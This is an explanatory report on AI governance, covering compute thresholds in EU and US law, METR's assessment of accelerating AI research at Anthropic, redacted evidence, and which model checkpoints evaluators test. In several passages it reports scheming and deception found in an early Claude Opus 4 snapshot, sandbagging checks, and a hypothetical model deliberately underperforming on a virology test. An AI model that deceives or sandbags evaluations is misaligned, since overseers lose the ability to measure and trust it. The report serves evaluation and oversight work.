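| Model | Compute counted | Total (FLOP) | EU (10^25) | California and New York (10^26) |
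|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | Pretraining only | 6.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Predecessor | With 30% added | 7.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Invented model | Pretraining only | 2.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Invented model | With 30% added | 3.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Successor | Pretraining only | 7.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Successor | With 30% added | 9.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below, by 6% |

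The 30% addition doesn't take any of these models over a threshold, but it brings the successor very close to the American one, which it would cross with an addition of 39%. Whether the successor crosses could therefore depend on the counting rules for reinforcement learning, including whether the total covers the compute used to generate the model's attempts. It could also depend on synthetic data, which the EU counts explicitly but California's list doesn't mention.

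All three laws count raw operations, and the successor's better recipe keeps its count below the American threshold. Its effective compute is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a model of the same quality built with the old recipe would have been well above that threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

The main defence of these thresholds is that they only determine which models get closer scrutiny. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute an initial filter. It is easy to calculate, tends to rise with capability, and can't easily be reduced without making the model worse. It also tracks cost, so small companies and universities mostly fall below the thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar case and adds that any threshold needs a mechanism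 for updating it.

Timing is probably the best of these arguments. A regulator can ask for a compute estimate before training starts, but can't test capabilities until there is a model. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and effective compute would both track risk better than training compute, but consider them too hard to measure for a first filter. They would generally use later evaluations to choose safeguards. The EU's approach is similar, since a provider above the threshold can still show that its model isn't among the most advanced.

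Thresholds based on revenue or spending have problems too. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares them with compute thresholds and notes that a measure that works today may work less well in a year. Revenue is a poor measure of what a particular model can do, and a well-funded newcomer may have no revenue. California's law uses compute to identify the models it covers and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before the law passed, describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Risk rises gradually, so a model just below any threshold will be about as risky as one just above it.

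Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pretraining compute is out of date. They made it partly because fine-tuning took at most about 14% as much compute as pretraining in the cases they knew, a share that DeepSeek's R1 has since passed. They also argued that no scaling law covered post-training and that measuring it was impractical because many developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Measurement is still difficult, but the EU and California were right to include reinforcement learning, because it is now a large source of capability.

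### Better methods and a fixed line

The usual objection to compute thresholds is that better training methods make any fixed number obsolete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are therefore likely to fail.

The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research finding that better methods have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach in 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026. A company could then use a sixteenth of the compute to build a model as good as one the EU once presumed to be high-risk, without notifying anyone.

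Whether this is a failure depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, should fall as methods improve. It should rise if it is meant to catch the newest and least understood models, because the leading developers also benefit from better methods and keep using more compute. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both and don't think the right direction is obvious.

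The EU's definition refers to the most advanced models, and by that standard the 10^25 FLOP threshold has become too low. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding it, and estimates added only a few more. With tens of models above the threshold, the presumption becomes less informative and more providers have reason to contest it. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would probably have a good case for doing so.

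Raising the compute threshold would not address the older danger, though. The Commission could designate some smaller models, but it would first have to learn that they were dangerous. It seems better to use a rising compute threshold to find frontier models and capability tests to find dangerous models below it than to rely on a single threshold for both.

### Compute used after training

None of these thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability increasingly comes from this compute, through longer reasoning, repeated attempts and software that lets a model work as an agent. In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts. This hundredfold reduction is unlikely to hold for every task. Repeated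 attempts help most where a model can check its own answers, as in mathematics and coding.

Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that improvements after pretraining would not let a model overtake others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. OpenAI's o3 is some evidence against this, because it was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a weaker base model. Some of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which the EU and California would count toward their compute thresholds, and some came from longer reasoning, which they wouldn't.

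Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not work well, because the total would depend on how many people used the model and how. The same weights could be below the threshold in January and above it in June. A regulator could instead set the training threshold low enough to allow for later gains, or test each model with ample compute. The EU's procedure partly allows for these gains, because the Commission considers benchmark scores and expected tool use when a provider contests the presumption.

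Ansari would keep training thresholds as an early screen and add monitoring and controls on deployed models. Of the 20 such measures Ansari reviews, 15 already have a commercial technical basis, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. People who download a model and run it on their own hardware also escape controls that rely on a cloud provider. For models that can be downloaded, a check before release may be the only one available.

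### Who can check a crossing

The developer has the training logs, so it is best placed to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the EU rules, it should have an estimate of the compute even before the run begins. Whether anyone else can check depends on the type of threshold.

The European Commission receives the developer's compute figure and method if the model is above the threshold. If the developer places the model below the threshold, the Commission gets no notice and would need another reason to investigate. It can designate a model whose provider failed to notify it, and can fine the provider. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies could help, since they can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Confirming this would be harder if the developer owns its data centres or spreads pretraining and reinforcement learning across several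 suppliers.

An outside evaluator with only API access sees none of these records, but a rough estimate can still show whether a model is above an absolute threshold if its compute is far enough from that threshold. Suppose an evaluator estimates the successor's training compute at 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and could be off by a factor of two either way. The true figure would be between 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is clearly above the EU's threshold but could be on either side of California's.

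Relative thresholds are much harder to check from outside. Using Epoch AI's estimate of yearly progress, an evaluator can only place the successor's effective compute between 6 and 150 times the invented model's. The evaluator can tell that the successor passed a fourfold step at some point, but not when, and so can't tell whether the developer tested soon enough. If the successor had used the same raw compute as the invented model, the range would be 2 to 50 times, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether it had passed the step at all.

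Anthropic's current wording, "significantly more capable", is even harder to check because it doesn't specify a number. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't assess the outcomes. A reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report came out on time. Under the fourfold rule, the reviewer could also have asked for two effective compute figures and calculated their ratio.

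## Telling larger training runs from faster research

Anthropic's current policy sets a number for how much AI progress must speed up before extra precautions apply. The cause of the speed-up also matters, because Anthropic wants to know whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and a company can also improve its models faster by training them on more chips. An evaluator who has only test scores can't tell these two causes apart.

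### The doubled-progress threshold

Version 3.4 of the policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic could reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions.

First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It compares the new rate with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than growth in staff, compute or general productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

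Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years (9 × 9).

Above the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for threats, including threats from the models themselves. The company also plans unusually ambitious security projects. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, and it hasn't set a level of confidence for the first condition.

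### Splitting progress into compute and efficiency

Effective compute is raw compute times the compute multiplier, so on a logarithmic scale the growth rates add up:

growth in effective compute = growth in raw compute + growth in the compute multiplier

growth in the compute multiplier = AI's contribution + everyone and everything else's contribution

The last term includes new staff and more computing power for experiments. Anthropic's numbers are convenient to count in triplings. A normal year has one tripling from compute and one from better methods. A year at double that rate has four triplings, which could happen in several ways.

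| Type of year | Raw compute | Compute multiplier | Triplings | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 1 + 1 | 9× |
| Faster research | 3× | 27× | 1 + 3 | 81× |
| Faster growth in compute | 27× | 3× | 3 + 1 | 81× |
| Some of both | 9× | 9× | 2 + 2 | 81× |

Suppose each tripling adds 8 points to a capability index. The index rises by 16 points in the normal year and by 32 in each of the others, so the scores don't distinguish those other years from one another. Only the year of faster research clearly could meet Anthropic's second condition. The year of faster compute growth fails it, and the mixed year is open to argument.

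An evaluator who has the raw compute figure can divide the total growth by the growth in compute to get the growth in the multiplier, but any error in the compute figure carries over to the result. Suppose the total grew 80-fold and the developer reported using 3 times the compute, which implies that the multiplier grew about 27-fold. If the developer left out some reinforcement learning and actually used 5 times the compute, the multiplier grew only 16-fold.

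Compute figures can't show how much of the multiplier's growth came from AI and how much from other causes. In the year of faster research, better methods brought two more triplings than usual. If hiring alone would have brought 0.4 of a tripling, AI brought the other 1.6, or 80%. But the 0.4 is an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which training logs don't record.

### How one large run can look like acceleration

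A single unusually large training run can look like faster research for a while. Suppose the developer finishes a new model every quarter and normally gains 4 points each time. In the second quarter of one year, it trains a model with 9 times the compute its usual trend would give, which adds 16 points. It keeps training at the larger size, and everything else continues as before.

Counting from the start of the year, the scores are 0, 4, 24, 28 and 32. A straight line through them rises by about 35 points a year, or 2.2 times the normal rate, even though research did not speed up. After another year at the normal rate, a line through both years rises at only about 1.5 times that rate.

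An evaluator who suspects a jump can look at the later models alone. Their scores rise from 24 to 28 to 32, which is the old rate of 16 points a year, so the line has moved up without getting steeper. This check requires several models, and possibly many if measurement errors are large. With the compute figure, the evaluator could identify the jump as soon as the large model appeared.

The same question arises about OpenAI's pretraining loss, which began to fall much faster in 2026, possibly because of delayed gains from larger runs.

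### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure both the size and the cause of the speed-up at Anthropic in the assessment it published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews.

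METR had unusually broad access. It received information that included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model, according to its own list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

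*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That check could have helped explain the speed-up, since a company that moves chips from safety work to capabilities research might progress faster without any help from AI.

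METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, and compared the period since October 2025 with March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

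The main estimate implies that one year now brings nearly as much progress as two years did earlier. Its interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

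METR's overall judgement also took into account evidence it couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with the judgement. It covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable answer. AP (2026) left out this limit when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, so METR's finding doesn't fully cover it.

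The choice of earlier period also affects how large the acceleration appears. METR acknowledged that an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate it. In the AECI figures that Kaplan published in December, the score rose by 10.5 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, or about 16 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, 1.8 times as fast. From Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet alone, the earlier rate was about 23 points a year, and the recent trend is only 1.3 times that. Anthropic's requirement of at least three model generations prevents a short burst like this from serving as the baseline, but Anthropic doesn't define a generation.

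### What METR thinks caused the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, the year of faster compute growth in the earlier table doesn't describe Anthropic, and most of the extra progress came from better methods.

METR was much less sure what had improved the methods. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

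The interviews offer some support for both explanations. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said that colleagues had left some ideas untested because each experiment took a day or two to build, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

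More computing power for experiments could also have contributed to the improvement. METR's confident conclusion was about training compute, but a company can triple the chips it uses for small test runs while its largest training runs grow at the old rate. The improvement would then seem to come from better methods, even though compute had caused it. Anthropic's second condition excludes that kind of growth too.

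### A jump from a larger model

Much of the apparent acceleration may instead have come from a single increase in model size, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models in 2026. If that increase was a one-off, a straight line fitted to the whole year would overstate the current rate of progress, as in the invented example.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue for a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. But he thinks the unreleased models on METR's chart rule this out, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model.

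dprkay tested an intermediate version by using Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart. With a jump at Mythos and a different slope after it, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to help with research, gave 1.69. dprkay concludes that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times. These fits rest on few models with large error bars, so they show that a smaller acceleration is possible without establishing it.

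METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out a jump in product scores. Suppose the compute in a developer's largest training run triples every year, but its products use models trained with a third as much. If the developer then releases the model from its largest run, its product scores jump by as much as a tripling of compute would add, even though compute growth hasn't sped up. dprkay suggests something similar for Anthropic. Mythos Preview's training compute could have been on trend, while that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 was well below the trend. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a compute figure for each model.

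The acceleration remains without the Mythos models. The remaining models improve by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. dprkay thinks Anthropic may be distilling Mythos into its smaller models, which would let them catch up. In that case, part of their improvement comes from compute that Anthropic had already used for Mythos, and counting it as faster research would be a mistake.

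### Reinforcement learning arriving late

Anthropic may have sped up in late 2025 simply because large-scale reinforcement learning roughly doubled the company's pace, as had happened at OpenAI in 2024. This explanation, which nostalgebraist favours, has little to do with model size.

Two points support this. First, nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so a doubling can clearly happen without them. Second, the rate of improvement in the best models across the industry hasn't doubled twice, to four times the original rate. Each company's rate doubled once, and Anthropic then took the lead. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it included every developer seems consistent with this, although METR explains that figure differently.

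Knowing what share of the compute went to reinforcement learning, and when that share began to rise, would help distinguish larger training runs from faster research. If the share rose sharply just before October 2025 and then levelled off, nostalgebraist's account would look stronger. A compute total wouldn't be enough, because a new way of training can raise the compute multiplier however much compute the developer uses.

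The two accounts also predict different trends. A new training method would probably give Anthropic a steeper but straight trend line, as it did for OpenAI, whereas AI that speeds up research should make the line keep getting steeper as the models improve. A year of data is too little to distinguish the two. METR thinks non-AI factors mattered more in late 2025 and AI mattered more by October 2026, which is compatible with both accounts.

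### Faster researchers and faster progress

Researchers can work much faster without models improving at the same rate. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions in informal Slack polls in October to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average estimate was about 12-fold, which METR considered very loose evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to improve methods to double overall progress if compute growth doesn't change. Methods must improve three times as fast if they account for half of normal progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty in the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

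Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her figure is close to the results of the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support because both are very uncertain.

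In the same model, a smaller boost, such as AI doubling researchers' effective labour, would make methods improve about 1.4 times as fast. Since methods account for half of normal progress, the overall rate would rise by only about 20%.

Kwa (2026) estimated the boost from coding agents alone. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that researchers' effective output had more than doubled, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That assumption may well be wrong, because AI tends to make code easy to produce. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion.

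### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that in the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below twofold, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

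METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

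This was a milder criticism than METR had made in May, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed then, too, that risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

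In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Cotra has a good case on the second condition, which only requires that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess of 80% easily meets that standard. Whether the first condition is met is much less clear. The main estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold, and some alternative estimates are well below it while others are well above.

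The answer also depends on what Anthropic means by the rate it would "expect". If it means the rate without significant help from AI, METR's central figures imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of less than two. By those figures, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Someone could accept all of METR's numbers and still agree with Anthropic's public statement from August.

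On the published evidence, Anthropic was close to the threshold in October 2026 and may have passed it. Cotra's conclusion is more definite. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so whether it meets the threshold could depend on the company's own forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

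### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment without METR's agreement, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

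METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the evidence METR couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Each of these bears on a different part of the threshold.

| Redacted evidence | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | How fast the compute multiplier grew |
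| Key intermediate measures | Whether other signs of progress agree with AECI |
| Details of bottlenecks | Whether the acceleration is likely to continue |
| Details of forecasts | Whether Anthropic expects progress to double even if it hasn't yet |

The estimates of algorithmic progress are the most important missing information for judging what caused the rise in AECI. Readers could have used them to compare growth in the compute multiplier before and after October 2025. Without them, readers have only the rise itself and METR's statement that training compute didn't cause it.

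dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher whose "favored interpretation" of the acceleration was a factor other than AI, but the factor's name is redacted. It could be the late adoption of reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects, or something nobody outside Anthropic has considered.

The lack of bottleneck data affects the forecast more than the measurement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't tell whether METR reached this view because, for example, Anthropic had plenty of computing power for experiments or because Anthropic's researchers had many untested ideas.

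The full evidence might not settle the dispute either. According to METR, much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it. METR notes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

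## Which version of the model was tested

METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a chart that identifies models only by labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early". Readers can see how each model scored but have to guess which product it became. Even a product name wouldn't identify the exact version tested, because developers save many checkpoints under one name and may give an outside evaluator a different one from the version they release.

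Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company takes snapshots at various points in training and also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic's own results come from the final snapshots unless the card states otherwise. External evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

### What a lineage record contains

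Suppose an evaluator tested checkpoint A of the invented model's successor, and the developer later released checkpoint B. The developer's record for B might look like this.

| Entry | Example for checkpoint B | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Fingerprint of the weights; API endpoint with safety filters off | Whether two scores describe the same weights in the same set-up |
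| Parent checkpoint | Checkpoint A | A and B share a base model, so better pretraining can't explain a change in score |
| Training since the parent | 3 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning on coding | Coding results for A may be out of date; biology results are probably still good |
| Safety training | Refusal training on biology added after A | A lower biology score for B may reflect refusals and not lost knowledge |
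| Known faults | Until 12 March, the API cut off answers above 8,000 tokens | Results on long tasks from before that date need repeating |

The identifier has to cover more than the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, so the same checkpoint could get two very different cybersecurity scores. The developer can identify the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if any weight changes. An evaluator with only API access can't check the hash but can include it in the report, so that an auditor who later gets the files could confirm which version the report describes.

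The amount of training since the parent checkpoint is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of training it was. In the example, 3 × 10^23 FLOP is only about 1.4% of the successor's post-training compute, but that much training on one skill could raise scores for that skill a lot.

Differences in safety training matter most in tests for misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training, which did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. That result estimates what someone could do with the model after bypassing its safety training, so comparing it with another company's score for an ordinary released product would be misleading.

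### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025

The version changed repeatedly while METR was evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model whose time horizon it judged to be on trend. METR published the dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 November | OpenAI gave METR access to an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | OpenAI added an endpoint that showed this checkpoint's reasoning; METR sent OpenAI its list of questions |
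| 7 November | METR received a second checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answered the most critical questions |
| 11 November | OpenAI told METR to treat the checkpoint from 7 November as final |
| 12 November | OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results, and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 November | METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review |

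METR therefore tested the second checkpoint for four days before learning that it was final, and learned of the possible bug a day later. It then had two days to repeat its work before sharing a preliminary report.

According to METR, the published results come from tests run after the warning unless the text clearly refers to an early checkpoint. This establishes when the tests were run but not exactly which version was tested, because METR doesn't specify in its report where the bug was. If it was in the software that served the model, METR probably kept testing the weights it received on 7 November. If it was in the training, OpenAI would have had to replace the "final" checkpoint with new weights.

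| Evidence in the report | Version |
|---|---|
| Time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes | Tested after the bug warning |
| Review of failed runs, to find faulty tasks | Early checkpoint |
| 31 reasoning transcripts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 11 from the early checkpoint, 20 from after the warning |
| 50 other reasoning transcripts | After the warning |
| Two long programming projects, five attempts at each | Three attempts by the early checkpoint, two from after the warning |

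Using the early checkpoint did not harm the review of failed runs, because METR was looking for tasks with unclear instructions or missing tools, and those problems affect every version of the model. The sandbagging check is also fairly reliable, since 70 of its 81 transcripts came from after the warning.

The programming projects are weaker evidence. The model failed all five attempts at each one. Five failures give 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 45%. But only two of the five attempts used the later version, and two failures only rule out rates above 78% at the same confidence level. Pooling all five makes sense only if the two versions were about equally capable. They may well have been, and GPT-5 also failed every attempt at both projects.

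The timing of OpenAI's assurances is also a problem. If OpenAI made its claim about the trend in effective compute on 10 November, it was describing measurements that METR made before the bug warning, some of them on the early checkpoint.

### When a result carries over

Retesting every checkpoint in full would take too long, so evaluators need a rule for reusing results. It seems reasonable to apply a score from one checkpoint to another when both come from the same base model, the developer has done little training in between, the tools and settings are unchanged, and a small repeat test gives a similar result.

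Earlier results should no longer apply when the base model changes, even if the product name stays the same, because every later stage of training starts from the base model. The condition about tools is needed because a new scaffold can greatly change a score, as it did when METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A small repeat test catches faults well but often misses modest gains. If checkpoint A passed 60% of 100 tasks and the evaluator repeats 20 of them on checkpoint B, the new score will be uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way. The repeat would probably reveal a bug that halved the score, but it would probably miss an improvement from 60% to 70%. The evaluator can learn more from the 20 tasks by choosing ones that A only sometimes passed, since B can't improve on tasks that A always passed.

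Some findings don't depend on which checkpoint was tested. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The answer to the second question would be the same for any checkpoint.

### Ceilings and demonstrated capabilities

Evidence that a model can do something carries over to later checkpoints better than evidence that it can't. If checkpoint A completes a difficult hacking task without cheating, it has the ability, and further training will usually keep or strengthen it. Even if a later checkpoint B refuses the task, somebody might get round the refusal. But if A fails 20 times out of 20, the evaluator has shown only that A's success rate in that set-up is probably below 14%. B could still succeed much more often, because the developer may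 have trained the missing skill after A was tested.

An evaluator can still use an upper bound from an earlier checkpoint if it is far enough below the level of concern. If checkpoint A's time horizon is at most 14 hours and the level of concern is 40 hours, the remaining training would have to nearly triple the horizon to reach it. An evaluator might safely rule that out if the remaining training is a few days of refusal training, but not if it is two months of reinforcement learning.

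METR (2026) reports observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 from 23 September, 47 days before the release date in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Any training after the September snapshot would probably leave the first conclusion intact but could weaken the second.

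Sometimes the evaluator can't establish an upper limit on capability even for the version it tested. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit.

In that evaluation, METR found that Mythos 5 generally did better than "an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview". If Mythos Preview improved between that checkpoint and its release, the gap between the two released models was smaller than the one METR saw. Evaluators comparing two models should record the lineage of both.

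### A warning about a version nobody released

Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date sooner than findings about its abilities, because developers deliberately train bad behaviour away. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of the model and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic thought the snapshot had a serious fault that made it too willing to follow harmful instructions from its operator, and released a later version in which it believed the fault was largely fixed.

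Apollo's finding was correct for the snapshot and useful to Anthropic, but anyone who quoted it as a description of the released model would have been wrong. It would also be a mistake to assume that a fault is gone because the developer says it has fixed it. The developer's statement is a reason to repeat the test, and until someone does, the evaluator has no result for the released version on that question.

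The time between testing and release was probably short for Claude Opus 5.5. METR had API access over 10 business days and published its summary on 22 September, the date of the system card, so it must have started by early September, at least two weeks before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. Having both versions lets evaluators check whether a low score comes from refusals or from a lack of ability.

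### What a series of checkpoints adds

With several checkpoints, an evaluator can plot a capability against training and see whether it is rising steadily, levelling off or changing suddenly. METR received two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, three days apart, which was too few for this.

Researchers can study such curves in openly released models. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman and colleagues published 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each, running from before the first training step to step 143,000. They looked at whether models did better on arithmetic and trivia questions whose terms were common in the training data. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this pattern appeared only after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training, so an evaluation of an earlier checkpoint would have missed it.

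The largest Pythia model took about a thousandth as much compute as the invented model's pretraining, and the series doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Pythia gives evaluators reason to expect that some changes also arrive late and abruptly in larger models, but they can't use it to work out when to look for those changes.

A sudden drop can be as informative as a rise. Imagine that the successor's developer provides five checkpoints from reinforcement learning, with these scores:

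| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 46% | 51% | 55% | 58% |
| Virology | 30% | 36% | 41% | 22% | 23% |

The model scored 41% on virology at checkpoint 3 and had lost almost half of that by checkpoint 5, while its coding kept improving. An evaluator who tested only checkpoint 5 might conclude that the model was weak at virology. Something between checkpoints 3 and 4 suppressed the score. The developer may have added refusal training, tried to remove the knowledge, or damaged it by accident. The model could also have started to underperform on purpose.

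The evaluator can narrow this down by reading the answers, since refusals are usually obvious, and by testing a helpful-only version of checkpoint 5. If that version also scores 23%, it would be useful to fine-tune it briefly on virology questions. A quick return to 41% would suggest that the model still had the knowledge. METR had no such evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.

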